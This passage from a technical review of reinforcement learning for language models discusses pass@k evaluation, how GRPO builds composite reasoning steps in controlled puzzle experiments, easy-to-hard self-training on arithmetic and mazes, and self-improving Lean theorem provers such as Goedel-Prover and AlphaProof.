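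The judge in Wen and colleagues' measure is also an imperfect filter. Over 1,024 attempts, a judge that occasionally accepts faulty reasoning will credit some lucky guesses. A judge that penalizes untidy writing could reject sound solutions from the starting model, which has not been trained to present its work. Most plausibly, guessing exaggerates the starting model's lead on math problems with short numerical answers, while the losses on code are mostly real.

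Checkers can also mark correct answers wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found graders that read only the first marked answer, so a model that wrote 20 and then corrected itself to 25, the right answer, got no credit. Such errors make a problem look unsolved when the model can solve it.

### What pass@k can and cannot settle

A claim of new ability based on first-attempt accuracy fails if the starting model can solve the problem by sound reasoning within a realistic number of attempts. The trained model may still solve the problem differently. It could have learned a general procedure for puzzles that the starting model solved only by luck or by laborious trial and error, and both models' solutions would count as successes. Researchers can better test for this difference with controlled tasks, where they know what procedures the starting model has learned.

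Popular benchmarks also leave little room for gains. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 19 solved problems but could lose 481. A fair account needs both these benchmarks and ones like *MATH-Beyond*, which have the opposite bias because they contain only problems the starting model failed and so cannot show losses.

How much the difference between reliability and reach matters in practice depends on how many attempts are feasible. A model can easily make thousands of attempts at a short puzzle. That may be impossible for a task that takes an agent hours or whose result nobody can check automatically, and a gain in reliability then has the same practical effect as a gain in reach.

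Most of this evidence comes from small models and short training. The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps. They found that drawing 32 samples per problem during training, instead of 8, raised pass@128 somewhat, and they left open whether much more training could eventually take a model past its starting point. Outside researchers can usually make this comparison only for open models, because it requires samples from both the starting model and the trained one. These experiments are therefore fairly good evidence of what a few hundred steps of standard RLVR do to a small open model, but much weaker evidence of what the largest training runs can do.

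## When does selection build new procedures out of old ones?

Several groups have tested whether training can build new procedures by using artificial tasks, where they can control what the starting model has learned and inspect how it reaches its answers. In the most thorough of these studies, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch on symbol puzzles, then compared RFT with GRPO and checked every step of every solution.

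### A puzzle whose ordinary solution does not fit

The puzzles use 20 letters and a fixed list of rules for expanding a letter into a longer string, such as a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. No two rules produce the same string, so each rule works backwards, and "nd" always contracts to q. To make a problem, the researchers expand a single letter several times. The model gets the final string and must contract it back to the original letter. Given "ndiq", for example, it can write ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

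The network first trained only on random sequences of single expansions and contractions, with no goal. It writes out each step in full, including the whole string before and after, so long solutions can exceed the 256-token limit. A solution made of single contractions fits within the limit at level 1, but is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. Above level 1, the network can therefore succeed only by taking shortcuts.

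The reward depends on the format and the final letter, and ignores whether the steps obey the rules. The model could therefore earn it with made-up steps. But the researchers know every rule, so a program can sort all the contractions into four kinds:

| Kind of step | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | qs → a | Applies one rule |
| Merged ("macro") | qiq → a | Contracts iq to s, then qs to a, in one step |
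| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Contracts nd to q and iq to s at the same time |
| Invalid ("spurious") | ndiq → b | No combination of rules allows it |

### What GRPO added

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. All 32,768 attempts at the top two levels failed, so the average success rate there is below about 1 in 11,000, with 95% confidence.

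RFT and GRPO then trained on the same mix of problems from levels 1 to 3. RFT improved faster at first but soon levelled off, while GRPO overtook it and was still improving at the end. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems. The GRPO-trained model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its training included neither level. This clearly extends the model's practical reach, but the starting model had never been trained to work towards a goal and was weak even at level 1, so it had more room to improve than a model trained on millions of worked solutions.

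The new procedures appeared in stages. Early in GRPO training, successful solutions consisted mostly of basic steps, which the model learned to apply more reliably. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered basic steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps came later. The model found new merged rules throughout training, fastest at around 10,000 iterations, but by the end most of its merged steps reused rules it had found earlier, so it did not depend on guessing a new rule for each problem.

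### Why RFT levels off

The model trained with RFT also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step alongside useful ones, and RFT trains on the whole text, so the model learns to copy the invalid step too. GRPO can counteract this because it also uses failed attempts at the same problem.

Suppose that n of G attempts succeed, and that a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all the attempts that contain the step gives

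√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The first factor is positive whenever there are both successes and failures. The step therefore becomes more common if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and less common if it appears in a smaller share.

The experiments used four attempts per problem. Suppose two succeed. If a valid merged step appears in both successes and one failure, the difference in brackets is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and GRPO strengthens the step. If an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and GRPO weakens it. RFT trains only on the two successes, which contain both kinds of step.

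This difference depends on the small number of samples. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited fresh samples and very small updates, RFT pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning, which helps explain its strong start. In the example, the invalid step appears in three of the four attempts but only half of the successes, so a model that exactly matched the successes would use it less. The problem arises when RFT repeatedly fits a few accepted texts, because nothing offsets the invalid steps they happen to contain. The formula omits GRPO's limits on the size of an update, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size. GRPO also does not detect invalid steps as such, so under the same formula it would strengthen a made-up rule that reliably led to the right letter.

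### What the first training must supply

Whether merged steps appeared at all depended on the first training. The researchers varied a weight that made contractions more likely whenever they were possible. For example, if a string allows three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a probability of 1/4, and a weight of 4 raises this to 4/7. A higher weight produces more contractions overall and more in a row.

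With a low weight, GRPO never reliably produced merged or parallel steps. Higher weights produced more of them, and earlier. To test whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, the researchers built another training set with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 gives, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it did about as badly as one trained with a weight of 1. A model needed to know the individual rules and also to practice applying them one after another, which is the sequence a merged step shortens.

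### Boolean circuits in a larger model

In the grammar, a merged rule is always the same string of letters, so the network could memorise it. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR, and changed the variable names with every problem. They used Qwen3-4B, a general language model, which had to simplify each circuit within 128 tokens. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens, fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time, and then applied GRPO.

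The fine-tuned starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the budget but rarely solved larger ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four over-budget levels, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used at least one valid merged step and no invalid ones.

The next table shows how often the trained model applied four merged simplifications correctly. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so "Y XOR Y" is always false.

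| Simplification | Required during GRPO | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third simplification resembles the first two, since all three remove a part that is always true or always false. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it, even though it is a standard textbook law that probably appears many times in Qwen3-4B's training data. The model therefore does not seem to have been simply recalling Boolean algebra. The learned operation extended to a similar simplification but not to a different one, although the samples are small, at nine and eleven circuits.

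### Composing known functions

An earlier experiment reached a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught the model each function separately. The model solved problems with the function's code in the prompt, and the researchers then removed the code and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions. Later prompts gave only the functions' names.

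A level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another. For example, removing repeated neighbouring letters and then reversing the string turns "hello" into "oleh". The second stage of training used some of the functions, and the tests combined the others:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy at level 2 | Accuracy at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
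| Repeated RFT on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included pairs also raised accuracy at level 4 from 1% to about 15%. At level 5, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On ordinary benchmarks, the lead usually shrinks with more attempts until the pass@k curves cross. The lead also shrank at levels 1 and 2, where the starting model already did well with many attempts.

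Models trained without reinforcement learning on pairs of functions failed mostly by ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. The model trained with it never ignored the composition, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function. The skill also helped with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but only if the model had already learned basic Countdown skills. Such a model solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with 17% without the string training.

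In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown itself and left out every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or an extension of it. The trained model still learned to produce these forms. It did worse when the complicated part came last, as in A/(B − C/D), because it had to choose the first division before working out the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when its four-number solution divided one number by an expression in the other three, compared with 88% when it divided one pair by another.

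Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama may have learned general habits of composition during its initial training, so Yuan and colleagues may have strengthened an existing skill. The objection is reasonable, since the starting model already solved about 5% of level 3 problems. Still, the model could solve far more by applying a general habit to newly learned functions.

### Why some experiments find no composition

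In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result they describe as in tension with the string experiment. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system, then trained it with GRPO on problems that chained three to five parts together. GRPO improved the model substantially if the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, but without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had learned to solve the parts.

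*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained some copies of the models on 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems, before giving every copy the same GRPO training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt before and after GRPO.

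| | No mixed examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Gemma was the exception in the first column because it had a few early successes, which gave GRPO something to reinforce, as in the string experiment. Before GRPO, it solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Rare successes therefore explain much of the disagreement, because knowing the parts does not help a model that never combines them correctly during training.

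Developers can also supply the first successes without human-written solutions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the parts of a problem separately, then joined the answers into training examples. They found that training briefly on these examples helped later reinforcement learning. Someone has to specify how to split the problem, and errors in the parts carry over into the examples.

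### Conditions for composition

In the clearest successes, the model already has the parts, the training problems force it to combine them, and failed attempts count against it.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that a model needs the component skills first. Its questions about invented people required a model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on these questions worked well if the model had already learned both to recall facts and to read them from a prompt. If it had learned only one of these skills, the gains did not carry over well to new kinds of question. With both skills, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model at up to 512 attempts. However, the starting model could already answer 24% to 35% of the combined questions, so it had some ability to combine the skills before reinforcement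 learning.

Practice on the parts alone rarely teaches a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but mostly failed when a problem needed two together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training on single insertions and deletions in a data structure barely helped with mixed sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of mathematics problems, where the second needed the first one's answer, reached 69.4% accuracy on three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after training on the separate problems.

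Some problems that appear to require two operations can be solved with one. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by a half-turn. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models to write grid-editing programs from 119 basic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on examples that needed two operations solved 18.3% of new two-operation tasks within 64 attempts. When the examples allowed one-operation shortcuts, it solved 0.6%. Adding GRPO raised the success rate slightly but did not help with programs of three or four operations. The string experiment may have gone further because its problems named the functions in order. Here the model had to find the operations itself, from about 14,000 possible pairs or 1.7 million possible triples.

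The evidence on penalising failures comes mainly from the two comparisons in which GRPO or a similar method beat RFT on the same problems. That evidence applies to models learning from their own error-prone attempts. In Qu's experiment, Gemma reached 96% with 300 correct worked examples, before any reinforcement learning.

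## How far can a model climb through problems of rising difficulty?

The composition experiments extended a model's abilities by a few steps, for example from pairs of functions to chains of four or five. Training in stages may extend them much further. A model that solves problems of size n can often solve some of size n + 1. After training on its own answers to those, it may be able to solve some of size n + 2, and the process can repeat.

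Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, from scratch on arithmetic, string copying and mazes. It had 14 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as GPT-J.

### From 16 digits to 100

The main experiment used "reverse" addition, which writes the numbers and their sum with the units digit first. The model can then work column by column, as people do on paper, and needs to keep track only of the current carry. The loop runs as follows:

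1. The researchers train the model on 2 million correct sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits.
2. They give it 50,000 new sums, one digit longer than before, and record one answer to each.
3. They continue training on all the data so far, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
4. They return to step 2 with numbers one digit longer.

This loop took the model from 16-digit sums to 100-digit sums, which it solved with near-perfect accuracy. The loop used no filter, because the model got nearly every sum of the next length right.

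Repeated sampling from the starting model would be very unlikely to produce a correct 100-digit sum, though Lee and colleagues did not measure pass@k. Even if each digit had an independent 50% chance of being right, all 100 would be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The loop therefore extended what the model could do in practice, although each round used problems that the current model could already solve.

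The model also seems to have learned how to carry. Random sums rarely contain a carry that passes through many columns, but after ten rounds, a model trained on sums of up to 19 digits was still nearly perfect when a carry ran through 20 columns.

The other tasks gave these results:

| Task | Correct examples covered | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or reversing strings of digits | Up to 10 digits | None | Over 120 digits |
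| Addition in the usual order | Up to 10 digits | Length | Over 98% accuracy up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 by 5 digits | Length and vote | Near-perfect up to 9 by 9 digits |
| Mazes | Up to 9 steps | Vote | 30 steps |

Addition in the usual order is harder because the model must write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit.

### What the filters contribute

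Without a filter, addition in the usual order got worse after a few rounds. Unfiltered multiplication reached only 13.7% accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems after seven rounds, even though the model wrote out its working. The model often skipped steps, so most of its wrong answers were too short.

Lee and colleagues' length filter uses this pattern. It discards any answer that is much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. The allowed difference was 2 characters for addition and 10 for multiplication. The filter doesn't need the correct answer, but it relies on the problems in a batch having answers of similar length.

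For the vote, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of the five gave it. The models averaged 31% accuracy on 5-by-6-digit multiplication, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. By the odds rule for imperfect filters, the vote was about 31 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Voting works here because independent models seldom make the same mistake in a long calculation.

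The vote can also discard many right answers. If each model independently had a 31% chance of being right on every problem, at least four would agree on the right answer only 3.5% of the time. The researchers could tolerate this loss because a program can generate as many multiplication problems as they need. With both filters, the model was nearly perfect on 6-by-6 problems after seven rounds and on 9-by-9 problems after 31 rounds.

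The five models needed to stay different from one another, because voting worked less well when they all trained on the same self-generated data. Extra data did not make up for the lack of a filter. A single model trained on five times as much unfiltered data did worse than one trained on the usual amount.

For mazes, the vote required three models to agree. It worked about as well as a program that checked whether each move in every route followed a real connection and whether the route ended at the goal. Checking only the moves helped much more than checking only the end point.

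### How errors build up

Mistakes in one round's data can make the next round's answers worse, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". If each round introduced errors on 1% of sums and every later round inherited them, accuracy after 84 rounds would be 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%. Accuracy on reverse addition was much higher because a network does not reproduce every mistake in its training data.

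To test how much error the loop could tolerate, the researchers added false answers in round 5 or round 20 and then ran five more rounds. Accuracy held up to a certain noise level and crashed above it. The model tolerated more noise in round 20 than in round 5.

The kind of error also mattered. In one test, the model stayed accurate when random numbers of the right length replaced up to 80% of the newest answers. Missing digits and digits that were off by one, the model's own typical mistakes, did more damage. A model can learn a wrong rule from repeated errors of the same kind, but random errors have no pattern to learn. The model memorised many of its individual mistakes, and its accuracy on those sums fell over later rounds, but it could still solve longer ones.

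### Taking larger steps

As training went on, the model could solve sums further beyond the longest it had trained on. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a faster schedule that added every new length on which the model scored above 99%. For multiplication, a similar schedule took 19 rounds instead of 41 to get from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 digits. Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, progressed even faster on reverse addition. However, the faster schedule relied on test scores to choose the next problems, which required correct answers that would not normally be available.

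*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that problem length can double at every stage in a simple case, where a one-layer network tracks an object through a series of shuffles. After the network trains on its own worked solutions of length 2ᵏ, it can solve problems of length 2ᵏ⁺¹, so ten stages multiply the length by about a thousand. The result relies on every step following the same rules.

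### What the experimenter supplies

Lee and colleagues describe their gains as coming "without any additional supervision", and in the standard schedule they add no correct answers to the training data after the first stage. But they still supply millions of correct answers at the start and an ordered stream of new problems, and they rely on a good idea of what the answers should look like. They also choose the digit order and the layout of the working. They note that a model trained on multiplication without intermediate steps generalises too poorly for the loop to work.

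The tasks are also unusually uniform. The ninetieth column of a sum follows the same rules as the ninth, so sums of up to 16 digits already cover all the rules of addition the model needs. It still has to learn to keep applying them in a longer text. By contrast, a harder mathematics problem may need an idea that no easier problem contains, and there is often no agreed way to rank such problems by difficulty. Some theorem-proving systems generate their own problems, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments the model produced only the answers.

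Shin and colleagues found that progress can also stall on addition. They started with sums of 3 to 7 digits, with the digits written in the usual order, then used Lee and colleagues' length filter and added one digit per round. The model could solve nine-digit sums after the first round, but after 16 rounds it still couldn't solve longer sums. Most of its answers to ten-digit sums were wrong but had the right length, so the filter accepted them. Lee and colleagues had started with longer sums and far more examples, which may explain why their model kept improving.

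Shin and colleagues got much further by joining shorter sums into longer ones. For example, 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 become 1133 + 2244 = 3377. After eight rounds, the model was at least 97% accurate at every length up to 23 digits. The researchers had to exclude sums in which a carry crossed the join, because the combined answer would be wrong. In a similar run without that exclusion, about 61% of the first round's answers were wrong. The method therefore works only if someone knows which joined answers will be wrong.

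### When an easy-to-hard schedule beats a fixed mix

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a loop in which the model answers n questions per round and trains on the answers that pass an exact check. If x is its current success rate, a simplified version of their bound is

next success rate ≥ 1 − γ − K/√(nx),

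where K combines several constants and γ is a small share of questions that the guarantee leaves out. The product nx is the expected number of correct answers to train on, so a better model gets more training data.

For example, suppose K is 10 and γ is 0.05. With 2,500 questions per round, a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed a success rate of at least 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three, which is about where the guarantee levels off. With 400 questions per round, the guarantee after one round is only 4%, too low to be useful.

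Liu and colleagues then divide the questions into levels of difficulty. The staged schedule trains on one level per round, from easiest to hardest. The fixed mix draws equally from all levels in every round, with the same total number of questions. The comparison rests on two main assumptions:

- For nearly every question, the model's success rate is at least a fixed fraction of its average success rate.
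- The ratio between the success rates at levels i and i + 1 stays between (1 + 1/i)^β′ and (1 + 1/i)^β throughout training.

For example, if β′ is 0.25 and β is 0.29, a model that solves 60% of level 1 problems must solve between 49% and 50.5% of level 2 problems.

Under these assumptions, the main theorem gives conditions for the staged schedule to have a higher guaranteed final success rate than the fixed mix. The model's starting success rate must be above a threshold that rises steeply as the number of questions per round approaches a critical minimum. The gaps between levels should be moderate, because very small gaps make the staged schedule almost the same as the mix, while very large ones leave the model with too few correct answers when it moves up a level.

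The theorem compares guarantees, so the method with the higher guarantee could still perform worse. The theorem also doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' long climbs well. A model that has learned only 16-digit addition has almost no chance of solving 100-digit sums, which violates the first assumption if the mix includes both lengths. The theory better explains how a model becomes more reliable on problems it sometimes solves than how it comes to solve problems it practically never solves.

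Training may not need an explicit schedule that orders problems by difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified network, reinforcement learning on problems of mixed difficulty can lead the network to learn the easier ones first, which brings slightly harder ones within reach. If the mix has large gaps in difficulty, progress stops for long periods. The paper's multiplication experiments showed the same pattern, so having enough problems of intermediate difficulty may matter more than presenting them in order.

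### Tests in larger language models

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on several language models. When Llama-3.2-1B looked for shortest paths in networks, the staged schedule usually began to beat the fixed mix at about 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

A partly staged schedule worked best for Qwen3-8B on nine of ten mathematics topics, a set that excluded topics where the schedule made little difference. On sums with several additions and subtractions, drawing 87% of each round's problems from the scheduled level gave a final accuracy 17.1 points above the fixed mix. The fully staged schedule, which drew all problems from that level, was 10.6 points above the mix on these sums but did worse than the mix on four topics.

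Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, removed the exact checker. Gemma 3 4B solved puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and judged its own answers. It trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five:

| Training | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6 to 8 people |
|---|---|---|
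| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Mixed difficulties, one round | 41.1% | 16.7% |
| Easy puzzles only, two rounds | 43.3% | 20.3% |
| Easy, then harder puzzles | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Easy, then harder puzzles with true answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |

The staged schedule beat the mix, but it also had an extra round of training. Two rounds on easy puzzles alone did almost as well, so most of the staged schedule's advantage may have come from the second round. Qi and colleagues also found that self-training left pass@32 largely unchanged, which suggests it mainly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve in some attempts.

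Self-training can fail at the first increase in difficulty. Shin and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-2B 119 single text-processing commands and then asked it to chain them. In the first round, only 8% of the chains it wrote directly were correct, and the filter checked only their syntax. After three rounds of training on such chains, accuracy was at most 11% on chains of two to six commands. When they instead had the model write each command separately and joined the results, 91% of the first-round chains were correct. Training on chains of up to four commands then gave 83% to 94% accuracy on chains of two to six.

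*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of a similar approach, in which the learner creates its own easier problems by splitting long ones into short pieces.

Competition mathematics problems have no simple measure of size, but a model's own success rate can measure their difficulty. *Question Begets Question* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on new problems derived from ones it had already attempted 16 times each. When the model had solved the original problems in 8 to 15 of those attempts, its accuracy was still improving at the end of training. When it had solved them in only 1 to 7, its accuracy peaked at 14.17% halfway through training and then fell, erasing the whole gain.

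## Has selection found proofs and solutions that were new to people?

A self-training loop can find something new to people only if its filter works without an answer key, because nobody has the answer yet. In formal mathematics, a program can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. Some open optimisation problems also allow this kind of filter, because a program can score any proposed solution even if nobody knows the best one.

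### Expert iteration with a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small core program verifies that every step follows. Lean accepts practically no false proofs, but it can't check whether the statement is the one the user intended. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) at first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from an undergraduate competition. They then learned that one of the eight had been mistranslated into Lean, which left seven.

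People have written few problems in Lean, so Lin and colleagues trained two language models to translate about 928,000 ordinary mathematics problems into it. After another model checked the translations for faithfulness, they had 1.64 million statements, to which they added 140,000 from the existing Lean Workbook collection. In each round, the current prover wrote 16 complete proofs for every statement, and Lean checked them. The researchers kept one correct proof per statement and fine-tuned the original base model on all the proofs collected so far. A prover from DeepSeek wrote the first round's proofs, so the loop did not start entirely from its own samples.

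| Round | Translated statements | Of these, proved | Lean Workbook statements proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 20,600 |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 28,800 |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 29,700 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 30,300 |

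The largest jumps came in rounds 4 and 7, when the researchers added statements. While the set stayed at 882,000 statements, two more rounds produced only 17,400 new proofs. The jump in round 7 also overstates the progress, because nearly all the added statements were second translations of problems already in the set. A second translation can still matter, since the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with one translation of an exercise about even functions and in none with the other.

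On miniF2F, a test of school competition problems, the resulting prover solved 57.6% within 32 attempts, compared with 50.0% for the DeepSeek prover. Further training with GRPO raised the score by 3 percentage points at 32 attempts but by only 0.4 points at 3,200. Pass@k curves on ordinary mathematics benchmarks narrow in a similar way.

Most of these problems came from exams, competitions and online forums, so people generally knew how to solve them, but many of the formal proofs were new. The prover found 29,700 proofs for Lean Workbook, nearly double the 15,700 previously published from earlier systems.

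### Smaller gains and a way to restart them

BFS-Prover-V2, built by ByteDance and university researchers, writes one tactic at a time. Lean returns the new state of the proof after each tactic, and a tree search selects which unfinished proof to extend next. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL...*, ran about 10 million searches per round on roughly 3 million statements. They trained the model on tactics from the successful proofs, leaving out those to which it already gave a very high or very low probability. The low-probability tactics were often needlessly complicated rather than clever.

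Progress still stalled after some rounds. Xin and colleagues' explanation is that the prover becomes attached to a few styles of proof and stops finding others. Their remedy, a "soft reset", has three steps:

1. The current prover solves all the past problems again, often with shorter proofs.
2. The researchers discard a much larger share of the tactics than usual.
3. They train a fresh copy of a general pretrained model on what is left.

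The new model starts out worse than the old one but overtakes it after more rounds. The evidence is a score curve from one long training process, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the reset and how much from the additional rounds.

The 32-billion-parameter version solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems. The headline figure of 95.1% was reached by using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, to split each theorem into smaller goals. The extra 9 points therefore came from the scaffold and a second model, not from self-training.

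*OptProver* (2026) started from the 7-billion-parameter BFS-Prover-V2 and trained it on optimisation theory, a subject far from its usual competition problems. Two rounds of expert iteration raised its score on 400 undergraduate-level problems from 32% to 50% with 32 attempts per problem. The first round brought the largest gain, and the gains shrank in later rounds. The paper attributes this to early rounds picking up the easy and moderate problems, leaving those that need long proofs with little room for error.

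### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does, to find proofs in Lean. The network has 3 billion parameters, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs.

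A theorem prover needs many different problems to train on, whereas every chess game starts from the same position. To supply them, a language model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements. For each statement, the system randomly chooses whether to attempt a proof or a disproof. A mistranslated statement is still useful for training, because the system can learn from disproving it if it is false. The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, which rewards short proofs. This main stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

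For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives one. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simplified or more general versions, and AlphaProof runs the same reinforcement learning on the variants and the original. When every attempt at the original fails, AlphaProof can still learn from the variants it solves, much as models learn from the easier problems in the staged schedules of the previous section.

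Hubert and colleagues report these solve rates for past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, in per cent:

| Method and computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

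The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second, so the table does not show what search alone would achieve with the same amount. The low scores in combinatorics show that an exact filter and a lot of computation are not enough for every subject.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and Google DeepMind (2024) described the combined result of four problems out of six as the standard of a silver medallist. The computation took days, far longer than the contestants had. The people who set the problems already had solutions, so the result shows that AlphaProof could solve difficult problems it had not seen, but not that it could go beyond human mathematics.

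### Provers that receive invented problems

All the systems above depend on problems that people wrote. Prover-conjecturer self-play removes much of this dependence by training a second model, the conjecturer, to write new theorems for the prover. In STP (2025), the conjecturer takes a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a related theorem. Training rewards the conjecturer for theorems the current prover can only just prove. The prover then learns from its successful proofs, which lets the conjecturer move on to harder theorems.

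Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when such a loop keeps growing. They picture all theorems as points in an infinite network, with a link between two theorems if every possible prover has a similar success rate on both. Their analysis makes five assumptions:

- The loop starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
- After training on theorems with known proofs, the prover solves all but a fraction ε of them with probability at least p.
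- Success rates on linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can list the theorems linked to any given theorem.
- The network is well connected, in a sense measured by a number κ. Take any finite set of theorems and add up how many links each one has. At least a fraction 1/κ of this total must lead outside the set.

Suppose p is 0.4. A theorem linked to one that the prover has learned then has a success rate of at least 0.2, so 20 attempts have about a 99% chance of finding a proof. The loop adds that proof to its training data and takes another step outward. Chen and Li prove that after t rounds, with high probability, the prover can prove at least

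C × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

theorems, where C depends on the starting set. This grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). For example, if every theorem has four links and the network contains no loops, κ is 2 and ε must be below 0.125. With an ε of 0.05, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, because it guarantees that the prover can always take one step beyond its training data. Chen and Li acknowledge that standard learning theory does not justify this assumption. Whether real theorems form such a network is an empirical question.

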